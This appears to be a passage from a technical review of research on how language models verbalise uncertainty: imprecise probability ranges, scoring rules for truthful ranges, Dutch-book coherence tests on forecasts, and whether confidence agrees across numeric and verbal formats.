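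*Credal Valuation Networks for Machine Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2022) proves the condition on upper ends. If a set of probabilities gives one answer its upper value, every other answer still gets at least its lower value. The probabilities total 1, so that upper value plus the other answers' lower values cannot exceed 1. *The intersection probability* (2022) calls bounds "consistent" if at least one set of probabilities fits within them, and "tight" if each bound can also be reached by such a set. Walley calls tight bounds "coherent".

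If the other ranges rule out an end of a range, it is easy to correct without asking the forecaster again. *Justifying the Principle of Interval Constraints* (2013) explains that each range can be narrowed to the values the others allow. In this example, that cuts A's range to a quarter of its original width.

### Asking a model for ranges

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, applied these ideas to what language models say about their own answers. They wanted to separate doubt that comes from an ambiguous question from doubt that comes from not knowing the answer. In one of their examples, a model is asked which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India as options. England and Wales were joint hosts, so the model might give England 50% for either reason.

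To measure ambiguity, the researchers asked the model the most it would pay, for each answer, for a ticket worth $1 if that answer was correct. The prices had to total exactly $1. The researchers then computed the entropy of the prices, which is zero if one answer gets the whole dollar and highest if all the answers get equal shares. The $1 total doesn't quite fit an ambiguous question, because if "England" and "Wales" both count as correct, both tickets pay out and fair prices would total about $2. It is better to interpret the prices as how a model divides its support among the answers.

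To measure lack of knowledge, they tried three kinds of request:

- **Direct ranges.** The model gives each answer a lower probability, described as the smallest it considers plausible, and an upper one, described as the largest it considers defensible.
- **Ensembles.** Several models, or several runs of one model, each give exact probabilities. The lowest and highest become the ends of the range.
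- **Possibility scores.** The model rates how plausible an answer is and how plausible it is that a different answer is correct. The uncertainty score is the smaller rating divided by the larger.

For direct ranges and ensembles, the uncertainty score for a single answer is the width of its range. For a whole question, it is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. This remainder is the probability that could still go to any of the answers. In the table above, it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the ranges are coherent, no answer or group of answers can have a range wider than the remainder. The exact score is the widest range for any group of answers, but the number of groups doubles with each added answer, so the researchers use the remainder instead.

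The stated range for answer A is 0.4 wide, four times the supposed maximum, because its upper end is unreachable. Yang and colleagues checked only that the lower probabilities totalled at most 1, so an unreachable upper end would pass the check and make the model look less certain about that answer than its other ranges imply.

The remainder can also mislead when a question is open-ended and the list of answers may be incomplete, because it counts probability reserved for unlisted answers as imprecision. If a model gives the listed answers probabilities that total 70% and reserves 30% for anything else, the remainder is 0.3 even though every probability is exact.

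The prompt told the model that the lower probabilities must not total more than 1. If they did, the procedure repeated the request until the total was 1 or less. The same applied to the betting prices, which had to total $1. The final answers are therefore no evidence that a model's probabilities would follow these rules without the instructions and repeated requests. To test that, researchers would have to leave the rules out of the prompt and count how often the first reply broke them.

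### Varying noise and knowledge separately

On ordinary questions, nobody knows how much of a model's doubt comes from ambiguity and how much from lack of knowledge, so Yang and colleagues invented a task in which they could control both. They showed GPT-5 mini examples of a hidden rule that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so that APPLE becomes RNCCY. They gave the model more knowledge of the rule by showing it more examples. To add ambiguity, they changed more letters of the output to lower case at random. They ignored capitals in marking, so several versions of each answer were right.

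With 80 examples, as the chance of a lower-case letter increased from 0 to 50%, the entropy of the betting prices rose roughly with it, and so did ordinary uncertainty (1 minus a single stated confidence). The widths of the direct and ensemble ranges hardly changed. Possibility scores changed somewhat with the noise.

They then fixed the chance of a lower-case letter at 25% and varied the number of examples from 0 to 80. As the model made fewer errors, its direct ranges narrowed, but its ordinary uncertainty stayed high.

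These results support the distinction between the two kinds of request, but the single confidence may have been better than it looks. At this level of noise, the chance that a four-letter answer is all capitals is 0.75⁴, or 32%. A model that knows the rule but thinks that capitals matter should therefore be unsure of its exact answer. Its high uncertainty could be reasonable if it was answering a stricter question than the one the researchers marked.

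### Results on ordinary questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on existing question sets. Betting prices detected ambiguous questions better than the three other methods, which included asking for the probability that a question was ambiguous. The researchers then compared the prices with a rough outside measure of ambiguity, based on how often different answers appear with a question in a large collection of text. Given two questions, the prices ranked the more ambiguous one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the entropy of the model's predicted answers.

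The next table gives AUROCs for how well the other requests separated right answers from wrong ones on unambiguous questions.

| Request | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Four answers, a confidence for each | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
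| Direct range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Range from five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility scores | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

For GPT-5, asking for a range did about as well as asking for one number. The results differed by at most 0.013, and repeating a test typically changed them by 0.01 to 0.02. Combining five runs was slightly better but cost more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking directly for a range beat asking for a single confidence by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three sets. On MMLU-Pro, the simpler method of asking for four answers and using only the top answer's confidence produced much of the same gain.

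AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model could halve the width of every range and get the same result, so these figures don't show whether any particular range was too wide or too narrow.

The researchers also compared the ranges with the models' choices on AmbigQA. The models chose the answer with the highest lower probability more often than the one with the highest upper probability or the highest exact probability. Choosing by the lower probability is a cautious strategy known as maximin. This result doesn't establish that models follow maximin, because the lower probabilities may rank the answers in much the same order as another measure of confidence would. Comparing the choices with the middle of each range would help to distinguish these explanations.

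Probability ranges can also be used to decide when a system should not choose a single answer. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, trained several variants of the same model and took the lowest and highest token probability that the variants gave each answer. The system chose an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeded the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise, it returned all the answers still in contention. On multiple-choice questions, it chose a single answer 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases. The probability ranges reflect disagreement between the variants, and none of the models stated them.

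### Why truthful ranges are hard to reward

Researchers can test probability ranges by grouping many events and checking whether the share that happened lies inside the stated ranges. Manchingal and colleagues did this for their computed ranges, which contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups. But a model that gives a range of 0% to 100% for everything would always pass this test, because that range includes every possible share.

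Penalising width doesn't encourage forecasters to report the range they believe. Suppose a scoring rule applies the Brier score to the midpoint of the range and adds a penalty for width. A forecaster who believes 30% to 60% then does best by reporting 45%. Without the penalty, 45%, 30% to 60%, and 0% to 90% all score the same because they share a midpoint. If wide ranges earn a bonus instead, the forecaster does best by making the range as wide as possible.

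Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no scoring rule can strictly reward truthful reports if the truthful report must have the best expected score at every probability in the forecaster's range. Suppose Ann believes the probability is exactly 30%, and Bob believes it is between 30% and 60%. To strictly reward Ann for telling the truth, the rule must give "30%" a better expected score than "30% to 60%" when the probability is 30%. For Bob, "30% to 60%" must score at least as well as "30%" at every probability in his range, including 30%. These two requirements contradict each other at 30%.

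Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, cite a 2012 result by Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues. It shows that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule can strictly reward truthful probability intervals. The Brier score does this for exact probabilities.

### Ways round the problem

In Singh and colleagues' method, the person who will use the forecast announces in advance that they will pick a random point in the range and treat it as the forecast. If the forecaster reports 30% to 60%, the user might pick 45%, halfway along the range, or 40%, a third of the way along. The user then scores the chosen number with an ordinary rule such as the Brier score.

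This works if the forecaster resolves their own uncertainty with the same random point. Someone who believes 30% to 60% will then want the halfway point to be 45%, the point a third of the way along to be 40%, and so on, so they must report both ends truthfully. If every point is equally likely, reporting a flat 45% instead worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0075, and reporting 0% to 100% worsens it by 0.043.

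The method wouldn't necessarily teach a language model to give truthful ranges. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever answers get the highest reward on actual outcomes. Suppose a model can't tell a group of events apart, and 45% of them happen. Answering 45% then scores 0.0075 better on average than answering 30% to 60%, however little the model knows about the events. Training on this score would therefore push the model towards single numbers. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest recent work on scoring credal sets as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational procedure.

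Abdellaoui and colleagues use choices between bets instead of a score. The usual method offers bets on drawing a red ball from urns with known shares of red balls, and finds the share at which someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on the event. But that share depends on both the person's range and their attitude to unknown odds. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 30% to 60% chance and puts 70% of the weight on the lower end. They will match the event to an urn with 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39% red balls. The event's negation has a range of 40% to 70%, so they will match it to an urn with 49%. Someone whose range for the event is 35% to 55% and who puts 80% of the weight on the lower end will choose the same two urns.

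The researchers make the urn imprecise too. For a range of 30% to 60%, the matching urn has 100 balls: at least 30 red, at least 40 blue, and 30 of unknown color. The person must be indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. The person's attitude to unknown odds affects both bets in each comparison equally, so it cancels out. In the version with weights on the two ends of the range, this method identifies the range unless the weights are equal.

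In experiments with people, the ranges were narrower when participants had more information. They were similar overall to the ranges participants stated directly, although the stated ranges tended to be wider when information was plentiful. This gives some support for asking people directly, but less for asking language models, which have no money to win or lose.

Researchers can also check whether ranges improve other forecasts. Lyon asked 350 people for a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess on each of 30 questions about future events. He averaged the guesses, giving each a weight of 1 minus the width of its range, so a guess with a range of 30% to 60% had a weight of 0.7. Brier scores were on average 7.6% better than with equal weights (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 11.1%). Using the middle of each range instead of the best guess reduced the improvement to 4.8%. Both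 the widths and the separate guesses therefore contained useful information.

The same test could be run on several language models without deciding on a correct range for the event. It wouldn't encourage truthful answers, though, because a forecaster could gain more influence over the average by stating a narrower range.

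## Whether the answers obey the laws of probability

### The Dutch book argument

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen2.5 32B how likely a Democrat was to win the 2028 US presidential election, and it answered 60%. In a separate chat, they asked how likely someone who is not a Democrat was to win, and it answered 50%.

Anyone who treated these answers as fair prices for $1 tickets would pay $1.10 for the pair and get back $1, whoever wins. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book, and a set of prices allows one exactly when it breaks a law of probability. When the two answers total less than 100%, the loss comes from selling the tickets. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a 15% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 80% chance that it would not. Someone who sold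 both tickets at those prices would collect 95 cents and pay out $1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and notes a long debate over whether a convincing version exists. The simple version relies on what the entry calls the behavioural interpretation of belief, under which believing something to degree 0.6 means being willing to pay 60 cents for the ticket. Qwen did not offer to buy anything, so the argument shows only that nobody can safely use both of its numbers as prices, and any loss falls on the people who act on them. Li and colleagues describe software that flags a claim when its probability passes a threshold. If the model is incoherent, the decision can depend on whether the programmer phrased the question positively or negatively.

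Other arguments for coherence do not rely on betting. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, the philosopher David Christensen compares incoherence to a logical mistake. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" has made a mistake, and being more confident of P than of "P or Q" looks like the same kind of mistake, though the comparison still assumes that there is someone or something that has beliefs.

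An argument for coherence based on accuracy applies whether or not the source of the numbers believes anything. Li and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Predd and colleagues that, under proper scoring rules, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better however events turn out. Replacing Qwen's 60% and 50% with 55% and 45% slightly lowers the total Brier score of the two answers (lower is better) whatever the result, from 0.41 to 0.405 if a Democrat wins and from 0.61 to 0.605 if not.

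### The tests

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten tests of this kind. The table gives the main ones.

| Test | What the laws of probability require | Answers that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | A 60%, not A 50% |
| Rewording | Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability | 3% and 10% |
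| Consequence | If A can't happen without B, A is no more probable than B | A 80%, B 60% |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more probable than either alone, and at least their sum minus 100% | A 70%, B 60%, both 20% |
| Conditional probability | The probability of A, times that of B if A happens, equals that of both | A 50%, B if A happens 40%, both 30% |
| Total probability | The probability of B is the average of its values with and without A, weighted by how likely each case is | A 50%, B with A 80%, B without A 20%, B overall 60% |

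The examples for rewording and consequence are real answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan and 10% to a death toll that would "reach four figures". It gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas region and 80% to Russia controlling at least 75% of it.

### Measuring the size of a violation

At fixed prices, a bettor with a Dutch book could win any amount by betting more, so a measure of incoherence has to limit the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the total stake at one unit and calculate the profit that a bettor can guarantee. If a model gives probabilities of 60% and 50% to two events, exactly one of which must happen, the bettor sells half of a $1 ticket on each for 30 and 25 cents, then pays out 50 cents, for a guaranteed profit of 5 cents per dollar staked.

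Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves an event's price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee by moving the model's prices to coherent ones. If the model gives a to an event and b to its negation, the formula is:

violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

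For a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the two square roots are √0.30 = 0.548 and √0.20 = 0.447. They add up to 0.995, so the violation is 0.010. The repaired probability of the event is the first root divided by the sum, 0.548/0.995, or about 0.55, and the repaired probability of its negation is 0.45. Moving the prices to these values earns the trader 0.010 whether or not the event happens.

Paleka and colleagues set their threshold at this case, so any set of answers with a violation of 0.01 or more fails. The logarithms make the measure stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% that an event will happen and 1% that it won't also miss 100% by ten points, but their violation is 0.057. The first answer implies an 11% chance of failure and the second only 1%, a difference that matters to anyone insuring against the failure.

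### Early models and human judgement

In 2024, incoherence in language models looked much like incoherence in people. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" and "B and not A", then put the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these is:

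P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The errors followed a pattern known from experiments on people. Sums with as many plus terms as minus terms came out near zero. Sums with one extra plus term, like the one above, came out too high, and sums with two extra came out higher still. Larger models deviated less, but none was coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. In this theory, a person imagines N cases, counts how many contain the event, and combines the count with a prior expectation, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If the prior has strength β and the event's underlying probability is θ, the average answer is (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). With N = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50% become 34%, 26% and 50%. The underlying values satisfy the equation above, since 30 + 20 − 50 = 0, but the answers give 34 +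 26 − 50 = 10. Every answer includes the same added term, β/(N + 2β), which is 10 percentage points here, and one of these terms remains because two answers are added and only one is subtracted. The answers for an event and its negation still add up to 100% on average, because the pull raises one as much as it lowers the other.

The evidence for this account is indirect. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples, fits the same results, and that answering 50% to everything would produce similar deviations. They also found that repeated answers to the same question varied most when their average was near 50%, which both theories can explain but a constant answer can't. Their proposed link between the theory and how language models learn to predict text is a conjecture.

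Reasoning before answering didn't solve the problem at first. Paleka and colleagues tested o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, on questions from prediction markets. It failed 58% of the negation tests, 56% of the rewording tests and 41% of the conditional ones.

### Separate chats and a single chat

Filbry and colleagues gave three models 30 forecasting scenarios, ten each for negation, rewording and consequence. When they asked each question in a new chat, almost every combination of model and test had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the related questions one after another in the same chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

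The violation rate for separate chats is probably too high. Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation, however small, and sampled the replies with some randomness. A model that answers 35% half the time and 40% the other half would fail half of all rewording tests even if the wording had no effect on it. One pair of questions also isn't equivalent. The first is whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% are consistent, although the researchers list them as a violation. Gemini's answers of 30% and 35% do conflict, because striking down the restrictions would also block them.

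Even so, some contradictions are too large for noise of a few percentage points to explain. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% probability to a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan and an 88% probability to neither happening.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation to draw on in every chat. The improvement within a chat supports the first claim. But it doesn't require a settled opinion about Taiwan, because a model that has already written "35%" can subtract it from 100% when next asked about the negation.

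Suppose Gemini always made its second answer fit its first. If asked about a blockade first, it would answer 35%, then 65% for no blockade. If asked about no blockade first, it would answer 88%, then 12% for a blockade. Each chat would be coherent, but the probability of a blockade would be 35% in one and 12% in the other. Asking the questions in both orders, in separate chats, would show how much of the coherence comes from fitting later answers to earlier ones.

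Coherence within a chat is still useful to someone who asks all the related questions there, but not to software that sends each question to the model separately and combines the results.

A model's own earlier answers can also shift its token probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its previous answers in view. A coherent forecaster shouldn't expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction, since answers it generated itself give it no new information about the question. On average, Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. First showing it five answers sampled in the ordinary way removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty.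 They also note that a stable average is necessary for this kind of coherence but doesn't prove it.

### A model built to output probabilities

Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Li and colleagues compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose open-weight model, on 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels, such as "implies", "contradicts" or "neither" for the relation between two sentences. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" and from the percentages it stated.

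| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a label and its negation from a total of 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs that missed by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |

Qwen's stated probabilities were less likely than Jev's to miss by more than 0.1, but when they did, they missed by much more. Qwen's token probabilities were the least coherent, favouring "no" for both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, so these results may understate what it can do.

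The sum of the probabilities Jev gave to a statement and its negation differed from 1 by about five times as much as the variation between identical requests would produce, so noise alone doesn't explain its errors. The errors were larger when it had to divide the probability among three labels. When asked about each label separately, it gave probabilities that totalled 1.14 on average, and more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

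Exactly one of three labels applies, so the average probability should be 33.3% for a single label and 66.7% for "one of the other two". Jev's averages were 38.0% and 62.4%, which resembles the pull towards 50% in Zhu and Griffiths's account. But the account also predicts 62% for "not this label", which describes the same event as "one of the other two", and Jev gave 67.4%. The probabilities for these two wordings differed by 6.0 percentage points in a typical pair, almost as much as the whole negation violation, so the test may partly measure sensitivity to phrasing.

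Jev's negation violation was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions for an item separately or in one request. They had shuffled the questions and given them uninformative labels. A model may need to be given its earlier answers to related questions before it can make its later answers consistent with them.

### Total probability in seven frontier models

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) sent every question in a separate call, so no model could see its other answers. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which from how often the source's past reports were right. Given its record, one newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of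 closing is 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%.

Potash asked for the overall probability and each of its parts, then compared the direct answer with the one the parts imply. He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A model that gave the correct parts but answered 40% directly would have a gap of 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

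He also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that depend on the wording from those that persist across wordings. The figure for persistent gaps gives extra weight to large ones, so it can exceed the average gap.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation between gap and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
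| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The average gap is about 4.5 times as large for the least coherent model as for the most coherent. It is less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The part of the gap that persists when the wording changes is clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, and all these estimates are imprecise because they come from 83 cases. They still distinguish GLM from Gemini, which have the same average gap. Most of GLM's gap changed with the wording, so averaging several replies should reduce it, but much of Gemini's remained.

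The models had almost no trouble when an item stated every probability and asked for a simple calculation. The gaps were largest when an item used words such as "usually" and asked about a chain of claims that all had to be true. The average gap on these items reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

A chain of claims is a conjunction. In the best-known test of conjunctions, people often rate "A and B" as more probable than A, but five models made this mistake on at most 10% of items in *OptimismBench*. That test only sets an upper limit, so if A is 70% likely, any answer up to 70% for "A and B" passes. Potash's test requires a particular value, and Haiku's direct answers for chains with stated probabilities tended to be higher than its own probabilities for the parts implied.

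Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. GPT and Opus produced about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, Gemini and GLM produced 9 to 18 times as many and were less coherent. These models differ in many other ways, but Potash also found no relation between reasoning length and gap size when he compared the three wordings of the same question within each model.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

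The last column of Potash's table shows that, for every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a gap of at most 0.1, although GPT had only two such cases and Opus only four. Part of this relation is unavoidable, because if a model's direct answer is far from the answer implied by its parts, at least one of them must be far from the truth.

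A large gap is therefore a useful warning even when the correct answer is unknown, but users can't tell from it which answer to keep. When the gap was above 0.5, the answer implied by the parts was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

Paleka and colleagues asked whether more coherent models are better forecasters. They correlated each model's average violation of the laws of probability with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation means that the less coherent models forecast worse.

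| Test | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten tests | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined figures are only a little higher than the correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 between the same Brier scores and the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. Better models may simply be better at both coherence and forecasting. With another measure of violation, based on how far the answers differ from what random sampling would produce, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional test did well on both sets, but the researchers had ten tests to choose from and few models.

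Making a model more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer related questions, then replaced its answers with the repaired probabilities from their formula. The new answers were more coherent on the tests used for the repair, but not reliably on the other tests, and the forecasts didn't reliably improve. This is compatible with the proof that a coherent set of answers always scores better than an incoherent one, which concerns the set's total score. Moving Qwen's 60% for a Democratic win to 55% makes that forecast worse if a Democrat wins. The improvement in the other answer makes up for it, but that doesn't help someone who wanted only the first forecast.

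Even a useless forecaster can do well on these tests. As Paleka and colleagues note, answering 50% to everything passes the tests for negation, rewording and total probability. It fails the conditional test because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, and this may be one reason that test tracks accuracy better. But a forecaster that treated unrelated events as separate fair coin tosses would pass that test too, by answering 25% for "A and B" and 75% for "A or B". In Li and colleagues' test, answering 1/3 for every single label and 2/3 for every negation or pair of labels would satisfy all the rules. They therefore also checked how often each model's most probable label was correct, which was 63.8% of the time for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen's token probabilities.

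## Whether different formats give the same answer

A model can contradict itself about a single event by expressing its uncertainty differently in different formats. It might say that it is 80% sure the Suez Canal opened in 1869, then call the same answer "probably wrong" when the user asks for a word instead of a number. Format agreement is the degree to which a model reports the same uncertainty across formats.

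### Three levels of agreement

Two formats can give the same average confidence, rank the questions in the same order, or give the same value for each question. The invented figures below show that formats can agree in one of these ways but not another. A model states a percentage for each of five answers. The other columns show the percentages a researcher has assigned to three sets of words the model might have used instead.

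| Answer | Stated percentage | Words, set 1 | Words, set 2 | Words, set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| E | 50 | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Rank correlation with the percentages | | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average difference from the percentages | | 24 | 20 | 6 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are the same, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Set 1 has the same average as the percentages but a different order. Someone who sends the two least certain answers to a human checker would send D and E if they used the percentages, but A and B if they used the words. In Set 2, the two least certain answers are the same as in the percentages, but the confidence expressed is much lower for every answer. Set 3 matches both the average and the order,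 but answer E drops from 50% to 40%, which could change a decision that weighs the probability of a mistake against how serious it would be.

Comparing orders only requires knowing which words are stronger, while comparing averages or values also depends on how the researcher converts the words to numbers.

### Conflicting results

Researchers who tested in 2026 whether different formats give the same answer reached very different conclusions. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. They decided in advance that a rank correlation below 0.60 between two formats would count as failure, and every pair fell below that threshold.

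In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had four models rate their confidence from 1 to 10, then repeated the tasks with ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely". They found strong agreement between the two formats. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence with seven prompts. These varied the scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, 0 to 10), the key term ("probability", "confidence", "certainty"), and whether the model gave a number or picked one of 13 phrases.

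Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on 300 puzzles that can't be answered from the information given. In one, a pencil is in one of three boxes, the story rules out only one box, and the question is whether the pencil is in a particular one of the other two. They counted how often the model sounded certain anyway.

| | Models | Level tested | Result |
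|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Order | Correlation of 0.126 for number and label, −0.069 for number and pass, 0.247 for label and pass |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 30B, Llama 3.3 70B | Value | Agreement of 0.95, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect |
| Xia and colleagues | Mostly open-weight, 7 to 123 billion parameters | Value | Robustness of 0.913, where 1 is perfect |
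| Mazzaccara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Average | Wrongly certain in 14% of cases with words, 27% with an option to abstain, 80% with numbers |

### How much the statistics explain

The robustness of 0.913 and the correlation of 0.126 could describe the same model. Xia and colleagues calculate robustness by taking the standard deviation of each answer's confidence across the prompts, averaging it over all answers, and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0.913 means an average standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. When they reworded only the request for the answer, the average was 1.4 points. The score can't fall below 0.5, and seven random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.74.

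Suppose a model is asked for its confidence in two formats and picks 90% or 100% at random each time. The formats match on half of the questions and differ by 10 points on the rest, so the average standard deviation is 2.5 points and the robustness is 0.975. The rank correlation between the formats is still zero. A model that always gave the same confidence would have a perfect robustness score.

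The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, so their numbers gave little ranking of questions to compare with another format. Suppose a model used only two numbers, gave the higher one on 87.5% of questions, and chose to pass rather than answer on 30%. The strongest possible correlation between its number and its choice to pass would be 0.58. A threshold of 0.60 may therefore have been nearly impossible to meet for that pair of formats.

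Ties can't explain everything, because the actual correlation was slightly negative. The models also contradicted themselves in a way that doesn't depend on correlations. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass earned nothing. If a model has probability p of being right, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so it should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. At 90%, answering is worth 0.7 points on average, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

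Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided rank correlation because of ties and used an intraclass correlation instead. This is roughly the variance between questions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the mismatches between formats. If the variance between questions is 4 and the mismatch variance is 0.2, the result is 4/4.2 = 0.95. If the model gives nearly every question the same rating, and the variance between questions is only 0.1, the same mismatches produce 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. So clustered ratings lower this statistic too. A constant shift between formats also lowers it, but doesn't affect an ordinary correlation. The choice of statistic is therefore a poor explanation for the high agreement they found.

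### Scales and labels

A better explanation is that their two formats were very similar. Both had ten steps, and the prompt listed the phrases in order, so a model could match "to a very large extent" to a number by its position in the list. Ghosh and colleagues' five labels couldn't be matched one-to-one with the numbers from 0 to 100. High agreement between two ten-step scales doesn't show that a model uses "probably" or "unlikely" consistently with its percentages.

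In Xia and colleagues' test, confidences agreed better between prompts with different number scales or key terms than between prompts with numbers and prompts with phrases. Part of the mismatch comes from converting the phrases to numbers. The strongest phrase, "almost certain", counted as 95%, so a model that always chose the top of the scale would get 100% from the five numerical prompts and 95% from the two with phrases, a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The effect of the key term is also hard to isolate, because the "certainty" prompt, as printed, uses a scale from 0 to 10, while the "probability" and "confidence" prompts in the same group use 0 to 1.

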